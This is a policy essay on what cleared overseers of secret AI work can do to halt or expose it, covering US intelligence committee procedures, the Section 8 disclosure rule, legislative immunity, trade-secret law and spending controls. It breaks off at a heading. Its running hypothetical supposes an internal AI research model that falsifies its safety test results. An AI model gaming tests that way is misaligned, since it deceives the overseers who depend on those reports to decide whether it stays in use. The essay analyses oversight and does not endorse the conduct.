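# Remedies and halt powers for cleared overseers of secret AI work

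## What cleared overseers are and what binds them

A cleared overseer is a person or body outside the line of command that is allowed to see secret work and must keep it secret. The best-known examples are legislators on intelligence committees. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate government agencies from within, are also cleared overseers, and bank examiners have a similar role with the firms whose books they read. The public cannot watch the work, so it relies on a few people who can, and in return for access they give up the freedom to talk about what they see.

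The bargain matters for artificial intelligence because much of the most advanced work happens out of public view. Government agencies build and use AI in classified programmes. Companies use their newest models in their own research before releasing them, and may never release some. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect a growing number of the most capable systems to be used only inside the companies that made them, possibly for as long as they are in use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that these internal systems do not generate the user reports, press coverage and independent research that released products do, so regulators cannot work out for themselves which systems exist or what they do.

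This is a good argument for letting somebody in. It does not settle what that person could do on finding something seriously wrong.

### Terms, and an example to try them on

Secret AI work is AI development or use hidden from the public because a government has classified it or a company keeps it confidential. Internal use is a narrower term for a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it never releases. Stix and colleagues call this "internal deployment", and Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development because the model is already performing tasks and producing value. Training a new model in secret is secret AI work but not yet internal use.

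Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to do AI research. The model writes code, runs experiments and helps to train its successor, and it can stay in use only if it passes certain tests. An overseer learns in confidence that the model has falsified the test results. Management knows this and plans to keep using the model. In version A, the work is a classified government programme. In version B, the developer is a private company spending its own money. The scenario is plausible, since Kwon and Casper describe internal research systems that may have write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs, often with fewer safeguards than the versions customers get.

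The overseer's conclusion that the results are false is a finding, which establishes what happened but obliges nobody to act. Advice to suspend the model until someone has rerun the tests is a recommendation, which management may ignore. A remedy is an action available to the overseer that can change what the overseen body does, such as disclosing the matter, withholding money, or passing evidence to a prosecutor. The most direct remedy is a halt order, a binding instruction to stop or suspend specified work, backed by a penalty. An approval power also lets its holder stop work, by refusing or not renewing a permission that the work needs. If the overseer does nothing, work that needs its approval stops, while work that can be stopped only by a halt order continues.

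### How US intelligence oversight works

Two select committees do most of Congress's oversight of intelligence. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, after an investigation led by Senator Frank Church exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies, and the House created its own a year later. Both hold closed hearings and write the bills that authorise the agencies' spending. The law requires the executive to keep them "fully and currently informed".

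The duty is more exact for covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the United States hides its role. As the law professor Ashley Deeks (2023) explains in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, the President must determine that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must share that determination with congressional leaders and the intelligence committees, generally before the operation begins. The statute also calls this determination a "finding", but here the word means the President's authorisation, not an overseer's conclusion. The committees do not vote on the finding, and the National Security Act states expressly that the duty to report does not make their approval a condition of going ahead.

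In extraordinary circumstances, the President may limit notice of a covert action to eight people, the "Gang of Eight": the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Administrations have sometimes briefed only the four committee leaders, the "Gang of Four", a custom with no basis in statute.

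Inspectors general work inside the agencies but outside their operational chain of command. They can demand documents and interview staff, and they usually see far more of a programme than any legislator does. They report findings and recommendations to the head of the agency and to Congress, but they cannot order an operation to stop. The director of the CIA can forbid an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must then give the intelligence committees the reasons.

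Each of these people is under different secrecy rules. Senate rules forbid senators to disclose the committee's classified material except through the Section 8 procedure, which lets the committee, and if necessary the full Senate, release it over the President's objection. A senator who breaks the rule risks censure, removal from the committee or expulsion. House members sign an oath of secrecy. Committee staff and inspectors general need security clearances, and face dismissal and prosecution if they leak. The rules are strictest for the smallest briefings, where those present may not share what they hear even with colleagues and staff who hold the right clearances.

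### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On 17 July 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney met Senator Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat who had become vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee that January. UPI (2005) reported, citing Rockefeller's staff, that he first heard at this meeting of a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that listened in on the international communications of people in the United States without court orders.

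That same day, Rockefeller sent Cheney a handwritten letter saying that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" (Media Matters, 2006). He was neither a technician nor an attorney, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard (Katherine Shrader, Associated Press, *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals*). The restrictions on the briefing barred him from consulting staff or counsel. *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel* (NBC News) reports that the four committee leaders could not discuss such meetings with other senators, or even with the committees' own cleared lawyers. Rockefeller told Cheney that he was keeping a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope so that a record would exist.

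Rockefeller later said that the administration never addressed his concerns. The journalist James Risen, in a passage reproduced by the digital rights group EFF, found no evidence that Cheney ever replied. The programme continued for about another 29 months, until *The New York Times* exposed it in December 2005 and President Bush acknowledged it the next day. Bush cited a dozen briefings to congressional leaders as proof that the programme had not gone unchecked, which made the silence of those briefed, who were bound to secrecy, look like consent. Rockefeller published the letter only then, in response to Bush's claim.

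Others in the room remember it differently. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the committee, said he was "puzzled" by the letter and accused Rockefeller of feigning helplessness when a senator has real tools for influencing the executive. The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’* records a television interview in which Cheney dismissed the letter as self-protection and said that nobody at the briefings had objected. He added that Rockefeller had needed to ask the vice president's office for a copy, which conflicts with NBC News' account that Rockefeller fetched his own from the committee's secure rooms.

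Roberts has a point about senators in general, who can block nominations, propose laws and fight over budgets. But the steps he named, according to NBC News, were talking to him and raising objections with Cheney, and both meant more conversation among people who already knew. The stronger tools require a senator to persuade colleagues, and Rockefeller could not tell his colleagues what the issue was. Even the Section 8 procedure begins with a vote of the committee, and most of its members had not heard of the programme. Before that, the restrictions had left Rockefeller without a lawyer or an engineer to ask, so he could not turn his unease into a finding. Arlen Specter, a Republican who had once chaired the same committee, told NBC News that people in that position are informed but not consulted.

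### Proposals to carry the model over to AI

Most plans for cleared oversight of AI would widen access but barely address overseers' powers. Deeks's plan is the most developed for government work. Under the statute she proposed in 2023, the President would have to sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk tool. The determination would describe the tool, list the agencies that could use it, and conclude that the use was necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The President would then notify certain committees within a short period and keep them informed, including about significant failures. Her article also describes the War Powers Resolution, which requires the President to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 or 90 days unless Congress authorises them to stay, but her proposed AI statute has no such cut-off.

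Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* (2025) expands the plan. The title refers to AI systems that even their users cannot explain, used in programmes that the public cannot see. According to Patel's review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), the book adds a joint congressional committee on AI, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, and an independent expert board inside the executive branch with access to classified information. Patel doubts that the covert-action model fits, because it presumes separate, identifiable actions that someone can report, while an AI system may run in the background all day, and because members of Congress may lack the expertise to judge what they receive. In an earlier Just Security essay, also called *The Double Black Box*, Deeks suggests that allies and technology companies might restrain the executive because it needs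 their help. Patel finds this unlikely of companies that are pressing governments to adopt AI.

Deeks's statute might not apply in version A. Her list of high-risk tools centres on those that could start a conflict, use force, or lead to someone's detention or prosecution, and a model doing research might fall outside it. If the statute did apply, it would help by ensuring that the committees heard of the falsified tests as a significant failure. They would know more than Rockefeller did and have staff to consult, but the statute would give them no new way to stop the work.

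Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up an internal oversight board and a team that monitors internal use and enforces the firm's own policies. They also recommend that developers share information about capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. In version B, the internal board would answer to the management that has already decided to carry on, and the agency would have a document describing the problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, along with tools for examining the inputs, outputs and tool use behind AI-assisted decisions. Such records might well expose a falsified test. The offer would add to the overseers' expertise without changing their mandates.

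Two proposals do specify overseers' powers. One, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), is written for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority over the project. At set checkpoints, including one before internal use begins, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe for its setting. Work would proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could trigger a short pause through a designated contact. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would decide whether to resume. The President could also order an immediate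 halt.

This would very probably stop the work in version A. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that someone could sabotage the project by feigning a safety concern, and offers a weaker alternative in which staff may only request a pause. The board also may not be independent, since the design counts it as part of the project's leadership. The design has no counterpart for a private company.

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes giving Congress an approval power. A statute would forbid the executive to use AI in areas open to abuse, such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, until Congress passed a law permitting the particular system. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A new congressional office with cleared staff would assess classified proposals.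 Congress could also make an approval lapse if the executive neglected a required safeguard, which comes close to an automatic halt. O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might use the power badly, but thinks that automating the executive without closer congressional oversight would be worse. However, the plan leaves a gap for the running example. It approves testing and development in advance, because agencies need a working system before they can propose one, and a model that does AI research would probably count as development. The plan also doesn't cover private internal use.

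### Access without a halt power in December 2026

No US body outside the line of command now has both cleared access to internal AI work and the power to halt it. The intelligence committees come closest in version A, with the access and limits already described. In version B, even access is limited. California requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use but, as Kwon and Casper note, not the underlying test data, and officials cannot independently check what they receive.

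Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 lets federal officials examine some models in a classified review for 30 days before release, but it prohibits mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. Developers need not submit models they never intend to release.

The claim needs some care because the administration has not published the framework that governs these reviews. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also points to leverage the government has beyond any formal powers, through procurement, research funding and export controls. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The title of an article by Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, even refers to "de facto"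 licensing. This leverage mainly affects whether a model reaches customers.

The federal body with the most practice at testing unreleased models is a centre in the Commerce Department, formerly CAISI and now CAISSI. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute defines its responsibilities. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. They would still be outsiders to a private company, but when overseeing a classified government programme they would be reporting to the President's own staff.

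## Disclosure over the executive's objection

An overseer who cannot halt secret work may still be able to make it public. Disclosure does not stop the work by itself, but it can bring the matter to people who are free to act on it, such as other legislators, judges, journalists and voters. President Bush kept the NSA's wiretapping programme going after its exposure, and his administration did not announce that a court would supervise it until January 2007, more than a year later.

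Most cleared overseers of classified work would risk prosecution by publishing what they know. Congress is the exception. Each of its intelligence committees has a rule for releasing classified information even when the President objects. The Senate's rule is called the Section 8 procedure, after Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400.

### How Section 8 works

The disclosure power almost disappeared in drafting. *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Raiford, 1976) describes how one Senate committee voted 12 to 0 for a draft containing it, and another then voted 5 to 4 to propose a substitute without it. A compromise restored the power, and the Senate passed the resolution 72 to 22.

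Under the text in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, any committee member can request a vote on disclosing information the committee holds, and the committee must meet to vote within five days. Members decide whether disclosure would serve the public interest, and for most information a majority vote is enough. Further steps apply if the information is classified, the executive branch supplied it, and the executive wants it kept secret.

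In that case the committee must notify and consult the Senate majority and minority leaders before it tells the President. The Senate added this step in 2004. According to Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information*, the purpose was presumably to give the leaders a chance to settle the dispute before it became formal.

The President then has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest is grave enough to outweigh any public interest in disclosure. An objection from the CIA director does not count. If the President does not object within five days, the committee may publish.

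If the President objects, the committee (by majority vote) or the two Senate leaders (jointly) may refer the question to the full Senate. Referral is optional because the rule uses the word "may", although the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes it as if it were automatic. Once the committee has voted to refer, the timetable is strict. The Senate debates the matter in closed session, then votes in open session without further debate and without revealing what the vote is about. It can approve disclosure of all or part of the information, forbid it, or send the question back to the committee, which makes the final decision.

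| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| A member asks for a vote and the committee meets | 5 days |
| The committee consults the Senate leaders | **No deadline** |
| The President considers whether to object | 5 days from notice |
| The committee or the leaders refer the objection to the Senate | **No deadline, and no duty to refer** |
| The chair reports the matter to the Senate | Next day the Senate is in session |
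| Closed session begins | 4th session day after the report, or earlier if the leaders agree |
| Closed session ends and the Senate votes | 9th session day after the report at the latest |
| A senator may move to reconsider a vote to disclose | 2 more session days |

If everyone moved promptly, the procedure would take about a month, because the Senate often meets only three or four days a week. But a chair or a pair of leaders who opposed disclosure could delay it indefinitely by not acting after the President objected. A determined member might argue that the five-day rule for requested votes also covers the vote on referral, though nobody seems to have tested that reading.

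The House rule, clause 11(g) of Rule X, is similar but has no step for consulting the leaders. If the President objects, the committee may refer the matter to the House with a recommendation. If the House does not approve it, the matter returns to the committee for further review. *Declassification by Congress*, written by campaigners for the release of a secret chapter on the 9/11 attacks, points out that the House rule also differs in not expressly letting the chamber approve a partial disclosure. That could matter for AI, where the obvious compromise is to disclose that a problem exists and withhold the technical detail.

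Congress bases its claim to this power on Article I of the Constitution. As the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate* explains, that article lets each chamber set its own rules and judge which parts of its proceedings require secrecy. Executive agencies have been slow to concede the point. A CIA analysis of the new resolution described Section 8 as a right that the resolution "asserts", and the government's Information Security Oversight Office used much the same word in 2007. President Carter, however, passed on his Attorney General's advice that Congress could publish the intelligence budget total.

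### What "never used" means

In 2013 the Anchorage Daily News ran a report that the Senate committee had never used Section 8 in almost 40 years. Point of Order says only that the full Senate has apparently never voted under it. There is no known case in which the committee published classified information after a President formally objected, and no known Senate vote on whether it should. The committee meets behind closed doors, so an unsuccessful attempt could have gone unnoticed. Bob Graham, who chaired it from 2001 to January 2003, said the committee held no votes on declassifying anything in that time.

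Both chambers had faced this question in the months before the Senate wrote Section 8. In 1975 President Ford objected to the publication of a Senate investigation into CIA assassination plots. The Senate discussed the report in a secret session but took no vote on releasing it, and Senator Church's committee published it anyway. Two months later the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold a report by its own investigating committee until the President had cleared it. Somebody leaked it to the press. The drafters of Section 8 therefore knew that a committee might defy a President and that a chamber might refuse to back its own committee.

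The new Senate committee came closest to using its power in 1977, when it voted on whether the public should know how much the country spent on intelligence. The Church committee had already voted 8 to 3 to publish the total. After the director of central intelligence, George Bush, appealed to it and Ford sent a letter of objection, the Church committee voted 6 to 5 to leave the matter to the full Senate, which put it off until the new committee could study it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Whether Disclosure of Funds for the Intelligence Activities of the United States* (1977) records that, after its study, the committee voted 9 to 8 to recommend that the Senate publish a single figure for the coming year.

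The committee made its recommendation to the Senate as part of a study required elsewhere in the resolution, so it was not using Section 8 to publish the total itself. It also had no objection to overcome, since Carter had authorised his director of central intelligence, Stansfield Turner, to release the total. Even so, the Senate had still not considered the recommendation in 1978, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee report from that year. Congress declared in 1991 and 1992 that the total should be public, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), but both chambers voted against publication in later years. A conference agreement described by the National Coalition for History made annual publication compulsory in 2007, thirty years after the committee's vote.

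The committee's report on pre-war intelligence about Iraq was a harder case, because the executive did resist. In June 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee (2004) approved the report unanimously, and Roberts and Rockefeller, who still led it, said they were "extremely disappointed" by the CIA's "excessive redactions". A CIA official told Time that the deletions were meant to protect sources and methods, not to stifle criticism. With this complaint and a unanimous vote, the committee was very well placed to begin the Section 8 procedure. It negotiated with the CIA instead and published the report that July with passages still blacked out.

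The same argument recurred in 2006 over two later reports on Iraq. Roberts, Senator Ron Wyden and other members asked a new advisory body, the Public Interest Declassification Board, to review the deletions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the board replied that it could not start unless the President asked it to. In the Congressional Record (2006), a senator acknowledges that Resolution 400 sets out a declassification process but proposes to release the text through an amendment to a bill.

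Graham came closest to making a direct request under Section 8. The two intelligence committees' joint inquiry into the 9/11 attacks had produced a 28-page chapter on support the hijackers may have received from abroad, and the Bush administration kept it classified. In July 2003 Graham asked the Senate committee to release parts of the inquiry's report. Roberts and Rockefeller refused in September without holding a vote, saying release could harm counterterrorism work. Graham had left the committee in January, so he could not use the rule that lets any member force a vote. Rockefeller signed the refusal only two months after his own protest to Cheney. The chapter stayed secret until July 2016, when Congress published it after the executive had declassified most of the text.

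The last of these disputes concerned the committee's investigation of CIA detention and interrogation, which cost $40 million and produced a report of about 6,000 pages. The committee approved the report in December 2012 and voted in April 2014 to send a summary to the President for declassification. The CIA returned the summary that August with heavy deletions. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, refused to publish it in that form, and the two sides argued for four months. The summary appeared in December 2014 with fewer deletions, while the full report remained classified. The committee again did not hold a Section 8 vote.

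### The House memo of 2018

The House committee used its rule on 29 January 2018, when it voted along party lines to release a memo accusing the FBI and the Justice Department of abusing their surveillance powers in an investigation connected to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The memo was prepared under the committee's Republican chairman, Devin Nunes. Zengerle and Walcott (2018), in *House panel votes to release Republican memo alleging anti-Trump bias*, noted that the committee had never used the rule before. The Justice Department had warned that releasing the memo without a security review would be "extraordinarily reckless".

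President Trump wanted the memo released and declassified it himself on 2 February, before his five days were up. The vote therefore shows that a committee can start the process against the wishes of the agencies concerned, but it is little evidence of what happens when a President resists. A 2024 WFAA fact check, which relied on a 2007 government report, missed the episode and found no sign that anyone had used the House rule.

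The safeguards also worked badly. That night the committee refused to release a reply by its Democratic members, and Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat, accused the majority of politicising declassification (House Intelligence Committee, *Rep. Schiff Availability After Vote to Release Nunes Memo*, 2018). A resolution critical of Nunes, preserved by GovInfo, alleges that he sent the President a version with material changes the committee had not voted on.

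A week later the committee reversed itself and voted unanimously to release the Democratic memo (Randall, 2018, *House Committee Votes to Release Democrats’ Memo on FISA Application*). Trump, who had backed the first memo over the FBI's objections, now had five days to decide about its rebuttal (Democracy Now!, 2018, *House Intelligence Committee Votes to Declassify Democratic Memo*). The White House refused to release it; the President's lawyer wrote that it contained sensitive classified passages. The committee could have tried to take the dispute to the full House, but the Democrats instead negotiated deletions with the Justice Department, and the committee published an edited version on 24 February.

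### Dead power or bargaining chip?

Some observers conclude from the Senate's record that the power is defunct. Others think it works as a threat, so the executive makes concessions before anyone has to vote. The record would be empty of votes either way, so counting them cannot show which view is right. More useful evidence would be whether senators know they have the power, and whether the executive makes concessions when they press it.

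Evidence about what members knew counts against the second view. When a reporter asked about Section 8 in 2013, neither Wyden, then the committee's best-known critic of secret surveillance, nor his Republican colleague Tom Coburn knew that it existed. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said that it was not part of the committee's "conscious tool kit". Lee Hamilton, who once chaired the House committee, thought Congress had been far too deferential to presidents over classification. Members have also repeatedly used other methods, including the advisory board in 2006. In 2007 Wyden wrote an amendment requiring the CIA to release a version of its inspector general's report on 9/11. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that Congress could arguably have declassified the document itself.

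Members have good reason to be reluctant, because their access depends on the executive's cooperation. In September 1975 the House investigating committee published a few words about Egyptian communications security over the executive's objection. Ford cut off its access to classified documents until the committee agreed to give the President the final decision on publication, subject to a challenge in court. An intelligence committee continually needs information from the same agencies, so it could easily lose more information than it released.

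On the other side, Kate Martin of the Center for National Security Studies described Section 8 in 2013 as one of Congress's tools for negotiating over secrets. The design supports her view, since Point of Order identifies three opportunities to settle after the committee's vote: the leaders may broker a deal, the President may decide not to object or to object only in part, and the committee may decide not to refer the objection to the Senate. The drafters expected formal disagreements to be rare, though Church thought the important ones should go to the full Senate.

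The executive has also made concessions. The CIA gave up some of its deletions in 2014, and the Democratic memo of 2018 came out within three weeks of the committee's vote. But these are weak evidence for Section 8 in particular, because Feinstein could also appeal to the press and to a sympathetic White House, and Senator Mark Udall, who had just lost his seat, would not rule out reading the detention report aloud on the Senate floor. Martin herself thought the committee had failed to remind the executive of its power.

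The threat of a disclosure vote probably has some value when a majority of the committee wants to publish a finished document on a subject the public already knows about. All the apparent successes are of this kind. There is no known case in which the threat exposed a secret programme that was still running. When the NSA was secretly collecting Americans' telephone records, most of the committee supported the programme, so a vote would very likely have failed. A minority that loses such a vote is not allowed to tell the public that it asked for disclosure.

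### One member acting alone

The Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution provides that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either chamber. The executive therefore cannot prosecute a senator for reading classified information aloud on the Senate floor, even though no committee rule allows a single member to disclose it alone.

Senator Mike Gravel tested the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause in June 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He called a meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings, read from the papers for hours, and placed the rest in the subcommittee's record. He then arranged for a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print them. A grand jury summoned one of his aides, and the case went to the Supreme Court. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Court held that nobody could question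 the senator about what he did at the meeting. It extended the same protection to the aide, but only for acts that would have been legislative acts if Gravel had performed them. The clause did not cover the arrangement with Beacon Press, because publishing a book was not part of the Senate's business. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court also refused protection to a senator's newsletters and press releases.

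The protection is strong but covers only certain places and acts. A senator may reveal a secret in a speech or at a hearing, and the press may report it, but the senator takes a risk by repeating it in a television interview. The clause also does not protect whoever gave the senator the information.

It also does not stop the Senate from punishing its own members. Under Section 8, the ethics committee must investigate unauthorised disclosures of intelligence and may recommend penalties up to expulsion, which takes a two-thirds vote. The Senate censured Timothy Pickering in 1811 for reading secret documents aloud in open session, and Benjamin Tappan in 1844 for passing a confidential treaty to a newspaper. It did not censure Gravel. *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), printed in the Congressional Record, makes any public disclosure outside Section 8 grounds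 for referral to the ethics committee. The prospect of losing the committee seat may be enough to deter a member who wants to remain an overseer.

Wyden tried to warn the public without breaking these rules. In May 2011, as the Senate prepared to renew parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after 9/11, he said that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted it. He could not say what the interpretation was. Congress renewed those parts that day. Wyden and Udall kept hinting at the interpretation for two years, with little effect, until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a court order in June 2013 that showed the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Wyden later credited Snowden with opening the debate that he himself had failed to start. Congress took another two years to end the bulk collection.

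Committee staff have much less freedom than Wyden did. The clause protects an aide only when the aide is helping with a member's legislative work, so it does not cover one who goes to a newspaper alone, and the member can waive the protection. The committee's rules also bar staff, including consultants and contractors, for life from discussing its work with outsiders except as the committee directs. Experts on an executive-branch board, such as the one Deeks proposes for national security AI, would have even less protection than committee staff because they would do no legislative work.

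This is a serious problem for AI oversight because the people best able to recognise a falsified test are likely to be technical staff or appointed experts. They would have to persuade a legislator to speak, and the legislator would be relying on evidence he or she might not be able to evaluate. A committee can partly solve this by calling its expert to testify at an open hearing, but the committee must consent to the disclosure.

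### Trying disclosure on the running example

In version A, the classified government programme, Section 8 can apply only if the information is held by the Senate intelligence committee, whose remit is intelligence. Other committees might oversee a research programme elsewhere in the Defense Department, and the resolution gives them no such power.

If the committee does know, one member can force a vote on disclosure within five days, but the majority party has one more seat than the minority, so a minority member needs at least one vote from the other side. A President who wants the programme to continue will probably object. The committee must then vote again to refer the question to the Senate, unless the two Senate leaders refer it themselves, and a majority of the Senate must vote to overrule him. At best this takes about a month, during which the model stays in use. A senator could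 instead disclose the information in a speech in an afternoon, but would risk losing the committee seat. Neither course would require the agency to switch the model off.

In Version B, the secrets belong to a company and nobody has classified them. Section 8 still applies, because its opening sentence covers "any information" in the committee's possession. The President can object only to the disclosure of classified information from the executive branch. If the committee had the company's falsified results, it could therefore publish them by a simple majority, and the President would have no formal say.

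The committee could have difficulty obtaining the evidence, because a company's own research is not an intelligence activity unless, for example, it supports the work of an intelligence agency. The committee would be more likely to hear of the problem from federal officials who had examined the model in a classified review. Their report would come from the executive branch and might well be classified, and if it were, the President could again object to its disclosure. A government review could therefore make a company's secret harder for Congress to publish. Other committees could demand the evidence directly from the company, and their members would have the same protection for speeches and hearings.

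Overseers outside Congress would have to consider trade-secret law. The federal statute protects business and technical information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The owner can sue someone who discloses it in breach of a duty of confidence, and can seek damages or a court order against further disclosure. Under a separate criminal statute, federal employees who reveal, without legal authority, trade secrets learned in their work face dismissal and up to a year in prison. That statute would apply to a federal examiner. A state agency official who received an incident report would need to check that state's confidentiality rules.

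The law makes an exception for people who disclose information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This would help an outside safety expert in version B go to the authorities if the expert suspected that the falsified tests broke some law, but it would not cover a call to a newspaper.

The model's code and training methods clearly could be trade secrets. The fact that the model faked its tests is a weaker candidate, since keeping it secret mainly helps the company avoid embarrassment and intervention, though a company might argue that competitors could profit from knowing it. But the expert's confidentiality agreement probably covers more than trade secrets, so the company could still sue for breach of contract. The prospect of paying for that lawsuit might keep the expert quiet.

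### Whether disclosure spreads the danger

A further objection is that even lawful disclosure can spread dangerous information, which the Senate could not take back with a later vote. A surveillance programme generally becomes less useful once its targets know about it, whereas publishing a dangerous technique can let more people use it. A full account of how the model falsified its results might help others build models that evade the same tests. If the tests measured the ability to help design a weapon, thieves and rival governments could learn from the published results which model was worth stealing.

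The usual reply is that an overseer can disclose that a problem exists without disclosing how it works. Computer security researchers do something similar when they announce that a product has a serious flaw but withhold the details until the maker has fixed it. In the running example, the overseer would only need to say that a model used for AI research falsified its safety tests, and that those in charge know this and have not suspended it. That statement would not tell a reader how to build anything. The Senate's power to approve disclosure of part of the information suits this approach.

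Senators argued over much the same point in 1977, when they considered whether publishing a single budget figure would reveal too much. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told the committee that a public CIA budget would have shown a jump when the agency was developing the U-2 spy plane, which might have alerted the Soviet Union. He also feared that one figure would lead to others, as had happened with atomic weapons, whose entry in the federal budget grew from one line in 1947 to fifteen pages by 1974. Turner thought that the government could stop at one figure "almost as well" as at none. Experience since 2007 mostly supports Turner, because the government has published headline totals each year and kept the detailed budgets secret.

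A brief statement may still fail, either because it is too vague to move anybody, as Wyden's warnings were, or because it sets off a search for what it leaves out. In February 2024 Mike Turner, the Republican who chaired the House intelligence committee, publicly urged President Biden to declassify information about an unnamed "serious national security threat". Other leaders called for calm, and reporters soon learned that the threat was a Russian programme to use nuclear weapons against satellites. An overseer can lower both risks by saying exactly which safeguard failed and whether the work is continuing, while leaving out the method. A statement by a committee majority would also be harder to dismiss than a hint from one dissenting senator.

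This approach works less well when the dangerous information is simply that something can be done. A rival laboratory that learned of a new capability might spend heavily to reproduce it, even without a technical description. If an overseer found that a secret model could design a new kind of weapon, even a one-sentence warning might do real harm. A falsified safety test is much easier to disclose, because the public can learn that the test failed without learning what the model can do.

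## Withholding money

Disclosure relies on other people to act, but Congress can also act itself by withholding money. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and a government programme that runs out of money usually has to stop. A spending ban forbids agencies to use money for a stated purpose. A cut gives them less money and lets them choose what to drop. A fence freezes money until the agency meets a condition, such as handing over a report.

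A fence is less restrictive than a ban, but it works only if the agency wants the money more than it dislikes the condition. Late in 2025 Congress wanted unedited video of US strikes on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. The Independent reported that a fence in the annual defence bill would leave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office with 75 per cent of its travel budget until he provided the footage. The next year the Senate Armed Services Committee was still waiting, so withholding a quarter of the budget was apparently not enough to persuade him. The committee approved a bill that would cap the travel money at 25 per cent, according to Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*.

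### How Congress controls a secret budget

No overseer can impose a ban, a cut or a fence alone. Each is part of a statute, so both chambers must pass it and the President must normally sign it. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled that a law cannot let part of Congress cancel an executive decision by its own vote. The conference report in the Congressional Record's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1994* (1993) applies the ruling to intelligence money, so that only a statute, not a committee's agreement, can "specifically" authorise an activity. Presidents do sign bills containing bans they dislike, because a veto could leave the agencies without funds.

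Most of the intelligence budget is secret, so Congress passes a public act that refers to a classified schedule of amounts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the total request for national intelligence programmes, $81.9 billion, but no breakdown. The schedule has the legal status of public law. It goes to the President and the appropriations committees, and any senator may read it under the intelligence committee's secrecy rules.

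The schedule is part of a longer classified annex, whose instructions to the agencies are not law. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, wrote this in a letter published in Secrecy News' *ODNI*, adding that agencies ordinarily follow the instructions anyway. A committee staff member agreed about the law but considered the text "binding in practical terms". That view may be optimistic, since agencies sometimes ignore even statutes. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the two intelligence committees complained that nobody had set up a Ukraine working group required by the previous year's act.

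The National Security Act adds standing limits on spending. Its funding section, published by GovInfo, allows an intelligence agency to spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorised, except for the CIA's contingency reserve and higher-priority needs notified to the committees. An agency may not spend any money on an activity for which Congress has denied funds. No part of the government may pay for a covert action until the President has issued a finding.

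Officials who spend money despite a ban also violate the Antideficiency Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations* explains that the Act covers conditions on spending as well as limits on the amount. A wilful violation is a crime, though no one is known to have been prosecuted for one.

The intelligence committees, whose members know most about secret programmes, can also lose the bill they would use to restrict them. No intelligence authorisation act became law from December 2004 to October 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* (2012) records that one-sentence provisions in defence spending acts authorised intelligence activities instead.

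### The Boland Amendments

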